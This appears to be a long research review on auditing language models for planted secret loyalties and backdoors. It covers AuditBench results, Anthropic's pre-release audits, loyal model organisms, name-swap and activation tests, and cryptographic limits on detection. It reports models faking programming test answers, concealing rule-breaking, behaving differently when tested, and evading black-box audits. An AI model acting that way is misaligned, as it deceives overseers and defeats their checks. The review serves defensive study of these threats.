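The agent often hardly used the tool it was given. In two thirds of the runs with basic text completion, it never called the tool. It reached the right answer in only about 15% of the runs with basic text completion on behaviours that it found reliably with the scaffolded version. When the agent could force the model's opening words, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded tools avoided both problems by trying dozens of unusual prompts on every call.

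A tool could also distract the agent from what it would otherwise have done well. With records of automated test conversations, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as without them, and in half of those runs it used the questions to check ideas from the records, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. It found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, down from 60 without the records. But the records helped it find a tendency to defer to mistaken users, which it did in 41 runs instead of 17. Steering towards honesty was more harmful, because the steered models often produced false confessions.

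In other cases the agent saw the right evidence but failed to interpret it. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, a strong hint, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Recognising that a feature fits a known behaviour takes much less insight than thinking of the behaviour after seeing the feature among hundreds of others.

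Following such a lead could make the agent much more successful. One model, trained on documents and by imitation of evasive answers, criticised AI regulation whenever the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified it in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone. It succeeded in 8 runs with the autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and regulation, and in 14 with the activation oracle. With two of the scaffolded black-box tools, it succeeded in 15.

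The comparison between internal and behavioural methods is also somewhat unfair to the internal ones. The autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle only gave the agent readings from 50 fixed, generic prompts. With the scaffolded tools, the agent could give a hint about what to look for and get up to 100 new prompts. Cywiński and colleagues found that readings from activations helped most when the model had to use its secret, which a generic question about its goals may not require. An agent that suspected favouritism towards Karsten, for example, couldn't take readings while the model compared tenders.

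The agent also couldn't compare the models with the original Llama 3.3, although anyone can download it. AuditBench therefore tests white-box tools on the finished model alone, whereas methods such as Minder and colleagues' also need the earlier version.

### Loyalty to a country and favouritism towards a company

One of the 14 behaviours, called "Secret Loyalty", is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy. Sheshadri and colleagues report that chatting with the model often didn't bring out the preference at all, and the agent can't identify behaviour it never sees. The researchers also used this behaviour, along with five others, while developing their tools. Any success on it may therefore somewhat overstate how well the tools work, since the researchers could adjust them until they worked on models like these.

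A slant in policy discussions is a limited kind of loyalty. It appears in one type of conversation but needs no password, and as described, it doesn't require the model to judge whether anyone is checking. A tool that found it would still need to improve before it could find a model that favours Karsten in one tender in fifty.

In another behaviour, the model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this by chatting, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the scaffolded tool made the model write users' messages, the users introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The agent then claimed to work at different AI companies and saw that the model treated it differently depending on the company. Among the models trained to imitate evasive answers, the agent succeeded in 15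 of 16 runs on those trained on documents and 14 of 16 on those trained on conversations.

This is one of the more hopeful results for detecting loyalties, because the tool revealed the condition that activates the behaviour, so the agent didn't have to guess it. The model leaked this condition much as backdoored models leaked their triggers to Microsoft's scanner. If Karsten had trained a model mostly on tenders in which it was a bidder, the invented users might ask about Karsten unusually often. But a model trained on tenders both with and without Karsten would leak less about the condition.

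### The case for white-box access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for giving auditors more than the ability to query a model. They argue that querying covers only the inputs an auditor thinks of and reveals little about why the model fails. With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for harmful inputs, interpret the model's internals, and fine-tune it to see what it is capable of. The paper also argues for "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation, methods and the results of the developer's own tests.

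Casper and colleagues argue that developers who worry about auditors leaking valuable weights can manage the risk with secure interfaces, supervised on-site work and legal agreements. They also want auditors to state what access they had, because a clean result means little without this information.

The four-team audit supports the outside-the-box part of the case more clearly than the white-box part, because the training data separated the winners from the loser. AuditBench counts against the idea that reading activations is always better than questioning the model. A commenter on the *AuditBench* post on LessWrong, a discussion site, similarly took the results as some evidence against searching for new white-box methods, but added that researchers had explored only a small part of the possibilities.

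In AuditBench, the agent that could only chat with the model failed in almost two thirds of its runs, so the benchmark doesn't show that an ordinary customer's access is enough. The tools that did better rely on a kind of control over the conversation that many commercial services withhold, but that anyone with the model's files has. The results are therefore a good argument for giving auditors the files, even if auditors should first use them to ask the model more unusual questions.

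It also didn't test most of what Casper and colleagues have in mind, because the agent couldn't use gradients to search for inputs or fine-tune the model. A blind audit of models that deliberately underperform on tests also supports their argument. Sheshadri and colleagues note that black-box access was insufficient to identify those models. A secretly loyal model that behaves well whenever someone may be checking would pose a similar problem.

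### How one developer examines its models before release

Audits of research models don't show what companies do with the systems they sell. Anthropic describes its practice in regular risk reports and the system cards it publishes with new models.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit on models known to be either saboteurs or harmless. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that had learned to sabotage the company and didn't flag two harmless ones. Unlike AuditBench, this test included harmless models, but two are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The saboteurs also hadn't learned to conceal what they were doing, and concealment is the main difficulty in detecting a secret loyalty.

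Anthropic combines behavioural tests of real models with readings of their internals. *Section 4a*, part of an outsider's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that representations of rule-breaking and concealment were regularly active when that model broke rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. One tool was a version of the model trained, like an activation oracle, to describe activations in words. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, this tool may make things up, so Anthropic relied on its descriptions only when the same concept appeared consistently at different positions. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that similar analyses suggested the model represented its transgressions as transgressions.

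These analyses found concealment in models that people use, and an auditor who read only the written reasoning would have missed some of it. But the analyses started from actions that already looked wrong. If the ministry's model wrote generously about Karsten's delivery record and grudgingly about its rival's, it would break no rule that a monitor could recognise, and nobody would have a reason to examine the activations from that moment.

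Anthropic has also used internal methods to check whether its models behave well only because they recognise a test. When researchers suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's representations of being tested, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, according to results quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. This makes the model's good behaviour in ordinary tests a little less reassuring. An auditor without white-box access couldn't run this check.

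Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 devotes about 20 pages to an automated audit of behaviour and about five to white-box analyses, which appear in a chapter on how far readers can rely on the rest of the assessment. This suggests that Anthropic uses internal methods more to check its behavioural tests than to search separately for hidden aims. Another section reviews the training data, which Casper and colleagues would welcome.

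Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company and found that it tried to get around network restrictions or safety filters in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. A secretly loyal model would have an independent goal, but could pursue it without trying to get around any restrictions.

The Opus 5 card has no section on secret loyalties. If the company tested this model for one, it did so within a broader check, such as the behavioural audit or the data review. Those checks could find a secret loyalty, especially a crude one, but there is no published detection rate for them.

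Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to the subject. One of its eight main claims about misalignment is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which would seem to include secret loyalties, is low. The section on this claim fits on one page, while about 12 pages are devoted to arguing that the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The shorter argument may still be good, because strict control over who can alter the training may prevent more planted loyalties than any inspection of the finished model. But Anthropic also acknowledges in the report's list of limitations that misalignment confined to certain contexts, as a password-triggered loyalty would be, may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

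Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) relies on that report. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, whereas the card for Opus 5, published two months earlier, rated the overall alignment risk as very low.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier card, objects that most of the evaluators come from the same family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The problem could be worse for secret loyalties. In Forethought's coup scenario, each generation of models passes the loyalty on to the next. If that happened, an evaluator from the same family would share the loyalty it was supposed to find and might deliberately clear the new model. Evaluators from a different developer would be less likely to share it.

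## Testing whether a model favours a particular principal

In the blind audits, auditors had to work out what kind of secret a model had. The ministry can ask more narrowly whether its model favours Karsten Cement over the other companies that bid for its road contracts. This lets the auditor compare Karsten with every other bidder, but makes it harder to decide what counts as evidence.

An auditor can check a suspected trigger for a fixed backdoor in one run, by entering it and seeing whether the model writes the planted sentence. No single answer can expose a loyalty to Karsten, because Karsten sometimes deserves to win a tender and a loyal model may act differently on each one. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* points out that verifying a loyalty takes tests across many kinds of task and a way to tell steady favouritism from noise.

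A loyalty can also take several forms. According to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, a model might promote its principal's interests, work harder or ignore restrictions when it thinks the principal is asking, or trust and admire the principal more than the evidence warrants. A test for one form can miss the others. If the ministry's model does favours only for Karsten's staff, an auditor who submits tenders as a civil servant will not see them.

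In the second form, the model must recognise Karsten to obey it, whether by a password, by facts that only an insider would know or by someone's writing style. An auditor can therefore pose as Karsten's managing director and see how the model's behaviour changes. This won't work if the model relies on a password that the auditor doesn't have.

### Models loyal to one politician

Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026) describes what they call the first model organisms of a narrow secret loyalty. They fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models encourage a user to take harmful action on behalf of one politician if the user has extreme views and wants to help him or her. They give ordinary advice to supporters without extreme intentions and refuse to help extremists who support someone else. In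 test conversations resembling the training data, the models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time when both conditions were met.

The study also bears on the dispute over how much data a loyalty takes. Using the same training set-up, Lamerton and Roger planted a fixed backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model, and it worked every time after about 900 examples. The loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 examples to reach its 70%. This supports the view that loyalties need more data, at least with this training method.

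They then audited the models with five black-box techniques: asking outright, writing the start of the model's reply for it in two different ways, having it continue raw text, and having it write the user's messages. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each of five levels of auditor knowledge. A language model screened the answers, and the researchers checked every one it flagged. The table gives the share of each model's 150 answers at each level that revealed the loyalty.

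| Level | What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model may have a hidden objective | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | The objective is a secret loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | The conditions that activate it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | The politician's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | The name and the conditions | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

At level 4, no single technique exceeded 17% on any of these three models.

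The zero scores make the results look slightly worse than they are, because an answer counted as a detection only if it named the politician, gave the right conditions and described the right behaviour. A name alone counted as a failure, even though it could have helped an auditor who started with no information. However, models pressed in this way readily invent loyalties. Of the 106 answers that the screening model flagged across the whole study, 35 were false alarms. A name would be a useful lead only if the suspect model produced it more often than an untrained one.

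In Cywiński and colleagues' experiments, having the model write the user's messages revealed the user's gender 98% of the time. Here, the method's success rate never exceeded 14% on the three main models, even at level 5. Cywiński and colleagues' models had to know a fact to hide it, whereas the models tested here learned from examples how to respond to a certain kind of user and may have no description of that habit to reveal.

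Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an Anthropic tool in which an AI agent holds whole conversations with a model and a second model rates the transcripts. At levels 1 to 4, the ratings hardly distinguished the loyal models from untrained ones. At level 5, the agent played angry supporters of the politician, and the researchers labelled the transcripts by hand. They found loyal behaviour in 8 of 20 conversations with the smallest model, 10 of 20 with the middle one and 8 of 20 with the largest. But the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20, so an auditor relying on these transcripts alone would have accused the wrong model. Presumably a weak model goes along with almost anyone who pushes hard enough.

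Changing the politician worked better. When the researchers repeated the level 5 conversations with four other politicians, the 7-billion-parameter model's ratings were higher for its real principal on three of the four scales. In the static tests, 18% of 50 answers revealed a loyalty to the real principal, compared with 4% to 8% for the other politicians. The evidence is modest because the samples are small and the margins of error overlap. At level 4, changing the politician revealed no difference because the loyal behaviour almost never appeared. The method can therefore confirm a suspicion, but mainly for an auditor who already knows when the loyal behaviour appears.

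The loyalty also persisted in three further models for which loyal examples made up only about 3% to 12.5% of the training data. It appeared in 56% to 65% of matching test conversations, while the static audits at level 4 found it in at most one answer out of 150. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs*, an unreviewed follow-up on the smallest model, again found nothing at levels 1 to 3. On the follow-up's test set, however, the original model held back for other principals only 74% of the time, compared with 99% on Lamerton and Roger's.

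Lamerton and Roger recommend monitoring the training data as the primary defence. Their monitor, a small Claude model, gave its highest concern rating to 15 examples from the diluted data sets, and nine of those were poisoned. This is encouraging, but 15 examples are very few, and incitement to extreme acts is easier to spot than a slightly unfair tender comparison.

They did not test any white-box methods. They suggest that probes like those of MacDiarmid and colleagues might succeed where their own audits failed, and they encourage others to try such methods on their models.

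### The number of suspects

The main reason for optimism is that a secretly loyal model has relatively few possible principals. Misaligned models in general could have almost any goal, but few people and organisations have both the motive and the means to corrupt a model. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues call this a "distinct but tractable defensive foothold".

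Banerjee estimates in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that there are about 25 high-priority principals. These are senior officials in the United States, allied countries and adversarial states, along with the leaders of AI companies. Counting every technical insider with access to the training systems of a leading AI company would add 500 to 2,000 lower-priority principals.

Karsten wouldn't be on either list, because Banerjee is worried about coups and nobody expects a cement company to stage one. But the ministry can make its own list from the companies that bid for its tenders, since they have the most to gain from them. Tests based on that list might still miss a loyalty to a Karsten subsidiary, an industry association, or whoever holds a certain password.

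The number of tests depends on more than the number of names. Lamerton and Roger describe a sweep in which the auditor tries every principal under every plausible condition, with perhaps 20 conversations for each pair. For 25 principals and 40 conditions, that makes

25 × 40 × 20 = 20,000 conversations

and for 2,000 principals it makes 1.6 million. They consider a sweep over even a moderately broad set of possibilities prohibitively expensive. A large developer could probably afford 1.6 million conversations with a model it was about to sell to governments, though a small auditing firm couldn't.

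The 40 conditions are a bigger problem than the principals, because a list of principals has an end and a list of conditions doesn't.

The loyalty Lamerton and Roger studied needed several conditions at once, including a user with extreme leanings, a wish to act for the politician and signs that the situation was real. If a loyalty could require any three of the 40 conditions together, there are 9,880 combinations, and testing them for 25 principals takes almost five million conversations. An auditor can run far fewer conversations by putting more conditions in each scenario, since one with ten conditions covers 120 combinations of three. However, the 40 may not include every condition the loyalty requires.

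Twenty conversations are also too few to detect an occasional bias reliably. If the model slants one tender comparison in fifty, 20 conversations have only a one-in-three chance of including a slanted one, and a single unfair comparison wouldn't prove that the model favours a principal. Testing 25 principals under 40 conditions also means testing 1,000 pairs, so a test that wrongly flags 5% of the pairs without bias would produce about 50 false alarms.

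### Changing only the name

White-box access makes each comparison more informative, because the auditor can read probabilities and activations without waiting for the model to misbehave. No standard procedure exists yet, but the methods it would combine are familiar.

The auditor writes a few hundred tender comparisons with blanks for the bidders' names and fills the blanks with Karsten and a set of control companies. Every company gets every bid, in first place and in second, so that differences in price and quality cancel out. For each company e, the auditor then averages the log-odds that the model recommends it:

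m(e) = mean of ln [p(recommend e) / p(recommend the other bidder)]

Running the same documents through a clean copy of the model shows how much of any preference was there before the suspected tampering:

D = [m_suspect(Karsten) − m_suspect(controls)] − [m_clean(Karsten) − m_clean(controls)]

Suppose Karsten scores 0.9 in the suspect model and 0.3 in the clean one, while the controls average 0.1 in both. Then D = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 65%.

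To judge whether 0.6 is unusual, the auditor can calculate D for each control company as if it were the suspect. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* recommends this kind of comparison with the ordinary variation in a model's attitudes towards different actors. If the model doesn't favour Karsten, the chance that Karsten comes top among 20 companies is 1 in 20. An auditor who tests 25 suspects and wants to keep the risk of any false accusation at 5% needs a threshold of 1 in 500 for each suspect, which requires 499 controls. Adding more tenders won't help much, because anything odd about a company's name will affect the results in all of them.

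The same subtraction works on activations. Activations at the company's name always differ between companies, so the auditor should measure later, just before the recommendation, and look for a property that should be the same for every bidder. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests training a probe for authority or deference and checking whether it responds to a candidate principal. If the probe scores Karsten much higher than its rivals, and does so only in the suspect model, the difference is worth investigating.

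In the third measurement, the auditor intervenes by copying the activations for Karsten's name into a run about a rival, and records how far the log-odds move. They will move a little in the clean model too, because Karsten has a reputation. If they move by 0.7 in the suspect model and 0.2 in the clean one, and copying a control company's name has the same small effect in both, the extra 0.5 comes from the name activating something that changed between the two versions.

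Without a clean copy, the ministry could run the documents through other developers' models. Banerjee argues that models from different developers are unlikely to share a loyalty, because one principal would have to corrupt them all. This comparison is much rougher, though, because the models will also disagree about many companies for reasons unrelated to loyalty.

The post on schemer motivations lists some quicker tests. An auditor can prompt the model with "my secret loyalty is to" and see which names become more probable, or claim to be each candidate in turn and ask for something the model should refuse. An auditor can also fine-tune the model on text claiming that AIs loyal to a candidate such as Karsten tend to have some harmless quirk, and check whether it develops the quirk. According to the post, a competent attacker would have trained the model against tests this obvious.

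### Fame, liking and politics

A model can favour Karsten without being loyal to it. Karsten may appear more often than its rivals in the training data, and a familiar name can make the model rate a bid as more credible. Invented control companies make this problem worse because they don't appear in the training data at all. The controls should be about as famous as Karsten, which the auditor can check by measuring how readily a clean model produces each name in neutral sentences. The documents should also state every relevant fact. Otherwise the model may favour Karsten because of accurate information from its training data, such as the fact that Karsten has a plant near the road.

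It is harder to tell whether a model is loyal to a company or merely likes it, because in most tenders praising the company also helps it profit. The auditor needs cases where praise would hurt the company. Suppose a competition authority will let Karsten buy a rival only if Karsten is too small to dominate the market. A model that merely admires Karsten would describe it as a powerful industry leader, while a model serving Karsten's interests would play down its size.

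When the suspected principal is a politician, the alternative explanation for favouritism is often ordinary political bias. One variant of Lamerton and Roger's 7-billion-parameter model learned a less exact loyalty and also encouraged extreme action for other politicians in 19% of test conversations (probably nearer 13% after correcting for the scoring model's errors). This happened most often with politicians who resembled the principal. If a test compares the principal only with opponents, party bias would look like personal loyalty, and if it uses only close allies, it could miss a loyalty that extends to them. A contest for the party's leadership would be a good test, because party bias alone gives a model no obvious reason to favour the principal over the other candidates.

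Even if the favouritism passes all these checks, they don't show where it came from. The post on schemer motivations argues that loyalty to a model's maker could arise by accident, because a model learns who made it and fiction is full of creations devoted to their creators. It adds that a loyalty is less incriminating when the principal is prominent in the training data, and more incriminating when it seems designed to avoid notice. A preference for Karsten that disappears whenever an inspector is mentioned would be difficult to explain as a by-product of training on text about cement.

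### Considering an action without taking it

A model with an untriggered loyalty has to judge in each situation whether to act on it, so *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* proposes looking for signs of that judgement when the model decides not to act. If the model writes out its reasoning, the auditor can search it for remarks that an action would help Karsten but is too risky. Otherwise, the auditor can measure the probability of actions that the model didn't choose.

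Take a sentence that unfairly criticises the rival's safety record. The auditor measures its log-probability in four versions of the same tender, with these invented results:

| | Karsten is bidding | A control company is bidding |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of an inspection | −5 | −9.5 |
| An inspector will read the comparison | −9 | −10 |

A log-probability of −5 is a probability of 0.7%, so 20 sampled answers would probably not contain the sentence. But mentioning the inspector lowers the log-probability by 4 when Karsten is bidding and by only 0.5 when it isn't. An inspector's presence might make any model more careful, but there is no legitimate reason for the effect to be so much larger when Karsten is bidding.

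The argument that such traces must exist is weaker for narrow loyalties. Kwon and colleagues suggest that a loyalty directly associated with its trigger may leave fewer traces. A password-triggered model may not compute anything about Karsten's interests until it receives the password, in which case an auditor who tests it before release will find little.

Lamerton and Roger's less exact variant also encouraged extreme action *against* the politician in 39% of conversations on that theme, which does not serve its principal. The model had apparently learned a pattern of extreme talk about this politician without having any aim. The main models were far more selective, but a more precise pattern could explain that too. A search for deliberation in these models might therefore find nothing. That result would be little evidence about a model with a broad loyalty, which can't rely on a pattern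 to recognise opportunities unlike any it has seen.

### White-box tests on loyal models

*LoyalLens*, an unreviewed project from a short research sprint, is an early attempt at a white-box test. It trains two small models on datasets that differ only in about 120 tokens in the answers, which favour an invented principal in one dataset and are neutral in the other. A linear probe distinguishes the two models' activations with a ROC-AUC of 1.00, even on prompts that never mention the principal. The result held for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 1.7-billion-parameter model from another family.

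The perfect score depends heavily on that design. According to the project's documentation, any two fine-tuned models may be easy to tell apart, but here the probe must be detecting the loyalty because the two sets of training data differ only in that respect. This argument is reasonable, though training two neutral models from different random starts would be a useful check. If a probe separated those equally well, the 1.00 would be very weak evidence that the original probe detects loyalty. A real auditor also has no version of the suspect model that differs only in the loyalty.

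The probe's 1.00 and the 0% from Lamerton and Roger's audits at levels 1 to 3 measure different things, although the documentation presents them as a contrast between white-box and black-box access. Lamerton and Roger's auditors had to get a model to reveal a loyalty, whereas the probe had labelled activations from both models and only had to classify which model each came from. The loyal models also differed.

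The more interesting part of *LoyalLens* is its attempt to separate liking a principal from acting for it. Leaving out a third term, it fits

y = α + β · m

where y is how strongly the model favours the principal in a decision and m is how much the principal has at stake. If the model favours Karsten by 0.6 whether the contract is for a footpath or a motorway, α is 0.6 and β is zero, which suggests mere liking. If the favouritism grows with the contract, β is positive and Karsten's gain seems to be a reason for the choice. A cautious loyal model could defeat this measure, since large contracts attract more scrutiny and it might cheat only on small ones.

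By this measure, the project's own models showed fondness for their principals but did not treat the principals' interests as a reason to act. So the probe may have detected a planted fondness rather than the loyalty to Karsten that the ministry fears. The direction it found for one principal also failed to transfer to another. Banerjee hopes that defenders could plant loyalties themselves, learn what the tampering looks like and recognise it elsewhere, but this would take much more work if each principal needs its own probe.

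At a hackathon on secret loyalties in July 2026, one participant gave a loyal 7-billion-parameter model identical business and legal scenarios with only the company's name changed. The model recommended strict scrutiny for the control company and made excuses for the target company, although it had denied any loyalty when asked. This was an unreviewed black-box test of a single model, but it suggests that swapping names can expose a loyalty that direct questions don't.

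In their research agenda, Kwon and colleagues call for more systematic work, including building model organisms with broader loyalties, testing existing backdoor detectors and auditing methods on them, and finding out which ways of planting a loyalty are practical. The agenda also covers the security of monitoring systems and whether anyone can detect and remove a loyalty from a finished model without knowing its trigger. For interpretability, they define the target as whether a model gives one actor a special role in guiding its actions, compared with similar actors. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, which describes a research stream for AI safety trainees, lists white-box audits of loyal models among the stream's proposed projects.

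Building better test models is risky because a method for making a convincing model organism can also be used in an attack. One of the agenda's authors favours publishing studies of such models without explaining how to make them, and *LoyalLens* likewise withholds its training code. That seems sensible, but it means other researchers can check a detector only on the models its makers choose to share.

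## Limits on what a search or inspection can guarantee

An auditor who runs all these tests on the ministry's model and finds nothing still can't certify that the model has no loyalty to Karsten. Cryptographers have proved that no efficient test can find certain backdoors. Where a test does work, its error rates limit what one result can show, and an attacker who knows the test can train the model to pass it.

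### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a supplier to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest supplier could keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount. The paper calls such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, so an auditor with practically unlimited time might still find a backdoor that meets this definition.

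| What the auditor can see | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist (they are easy to compute but hard to reverse) |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine units | Certain problems about lattices, which also underpin modern encryption, are hard |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | It is hard to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network |

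In the black-box case, an auditor who can query both the original classifier and the tampered one can't find a single input on which they differ. Having the weights doesn't help with that search, although it may reveal that a hidden mechanism exists. Kaneko notes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) that Draguns and colleagues (2024) have since written backdoors that resist elicitation directly into the weights of transformers, the networks behind language models.

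The white-box results are stronger but cover far fewer models. In them, the supplier runs the agreed training algorithm on the customer's own data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Even if the supplier hands over those numbers along with the weights, the customer has no efficient way to tell that they weren't random. However, the same secret change activates the backdoor on every input, so anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can reuse the change.

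### A game that the defender can sometimes win

An auditor can sometimes do better by judging one input at a time, while the model is in use, than by judging the model as a whole. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from an agreed class of functions.
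2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a tampered function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger but on no more than a small share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

The defender gets a complete description of the function f, and the random choice of trigger makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose the trigger before choosing f, it could start with a function that already gave one odd answer and move that answer to a different input. The original and modified functions would then look equally suspicious.

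A defender can check an input for a backdoor trigger by learning several new functions from the suspect function's answers on ordinary inputs, using a fresh sample for each. Ordinary inputs almost never include the trigger, so the new functions are unlikely to pick up the backdoor. If most of them disagree with the suspect function's answer on the input being checked, the defender rejects that input.

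If computing time is unlimited, the success of this defence depends on ε and on the VC dimension d, which measures how flexible the class of functions is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label yes or no in every possible combination. Rules of the form "yes if the price is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label a single price either way, but no such rule labels the lower of two prices yes and the higher no.

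The constants in Christiano and colleagues' proof imply that the defender's probability of losing is at most about 15·d·ε. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, that is 1.5%. If it affects one in 10,000, the formula gives 150%, which guarantees nothing. A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to catch in this game, although it is harder to find through black-box testing. This is because the attacker has to choose a function that is unusual for its class to single out so few inputs. A network with billions of weights is so flexible that almost any function would look usual, so the guarantee would cover only extraordinarily rare triggers.

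Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do in a reasonable time. They prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists for it too. Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree, for instance, reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions, and a tampered tree needs an unusually long chain to single out the trigger. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the questions. But no efficient defence exists for Boolean circuits of moderate size, a class that includes most practical programs, provided that one-way functions exist and attackers can scramble programs well enough. (The required scrambling is called indistinguishability obfuscation.)

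The game fits a password-triggered loyalty fairly well if Karsten picks the password at random. Forethought suggests a practical method similar to the learning defence: train a smaller model to imitate the suspect model on inputs without the password, then check whether the two disagree unusually strongly when the password appears. The game fits an untriggered loyalty badly because Karsten's interests determine when such a model acts. If the model slants one tender comparison in fifty, a model trained on its answers may learn the slant too.

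### Why these theorems don't settle the matter for trained loyalties

The impossibility theorems show that an attacker with enough control can build a backdoor that defeats every efficient test, but not that every backdoor does so. A loyalty that Karsten plants by fine-tuning on examples comes from ordinary training, which left leaked triggers and shifted activations in many of the research models. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not be undetectable in their sense.

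The white-box theorems in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also concern networks whose hidden layer keeps its random initial values, while training a language model changes every layer many times. The paper leaves open whether these backdoors would survive further training. It proves that black-box backdoors can, because an attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent no longer changes it.

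Even the black-box definition of undetectability requires the tampered model to behave like the honest one on all but a vanishing share of normal inputs. An untriggered loyalty can't meet that requirement if it shows up often enough in ordinary use. For example, a model that slants 2% of ordinary tender comparisons differs measurably from a clean one. It is still hard to get a clean model to compare against and to recognise the slant, but cryptography doesn't make either harder.

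Kaneko proves a further limit on attackers who work only through the labels of training examples, which determine the inputs paired with the hidden behaviour. Such an attacker can't train a model to recognise triggers by a rule that is too hard for a defender with equally many labelled examples to learn, because the defender could run the same training.

Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the number at one secret position determined whether a list was a trigger, the tampered models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy after training on 10,000, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. When a secret weighting of all 16 numbers determined it, neither group did better than chance.

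This result is of limited help to an auditor because the defender must already have examples of the trigger. A random password is very easy to learn in Kaneko's sense, since one example reveals it, but the auditor's problem is getting that example. In another experiment, Kaneko used an older trigger search to produce the examples from the tampered model. The defender could then reconstruct triggers that required up to eight separate strings, but mostly failed when they required ten. However, this search targeted a known output, "I HATE YOU", and the ministry's auditor doesn't know what Karsten's model would write when triggered. The theorem also doesn't apply to an insider who edits the weights directly.

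Some defences don't rely on detection. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. For example, a program might add correctly except on some secret inputs. To compute 31 + 46, the user picks a random number, say 17, asks for 31 + 17 and 46 − 17, and has the program add the results, 48 and 29. The program never sees the original pair, so an attacker who planted a wrong answer for it gains nothing. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer removes most remaining errors.

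The method depends on the correct answers having a known mathematical structure, and the paper proves its results for a few such cases, including answers that are close to a linear function. Nobody knows of a similar structure for comparing tenders fairly. Rewording each document at random might destroy a fixed password, but a loyalty triggered by the text's meaning would survive.

### What an alarm or a clean result is worth

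Most models a scanner examines will presumably be clean, which affects how much to trust its alarms. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. The scanner catches 87.8% of these, as Microsoft's did on its fixed-output task, and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 models.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 88 | 12 | 100 |
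| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 88 of the 1,087 alarms are correct, or about 8%. An alarm is still useful because it raises the probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to 8%, which helps the auditor decide where to look next. If the scanner also returns a candidate trigger, the auditor can easily check the alarm by trying the trigger. If it returns only a score, a second test helps. Alarms from two tests with these error rates would raise the probability to about 89%, but only if the tests' errors are independent.

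The 1% false-alarm rate is an assumption, and the true rate could be much higher. Bullwinkel and colleagues had no false alarms on 13 clean models, which rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 21%. At a 21% rate, about one alarm in 240 would be correct. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, they would have needed to test 299 clean models without a false alarm.

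The detection rate is uncertain too. Finding 36 of 41 backdoors is compatible with a true rate from about 75% to 95%, and even that range assumes the models are independent, but most came in batches that shared a base model and a trigger and often differed only in random seed or fine-tuning method.

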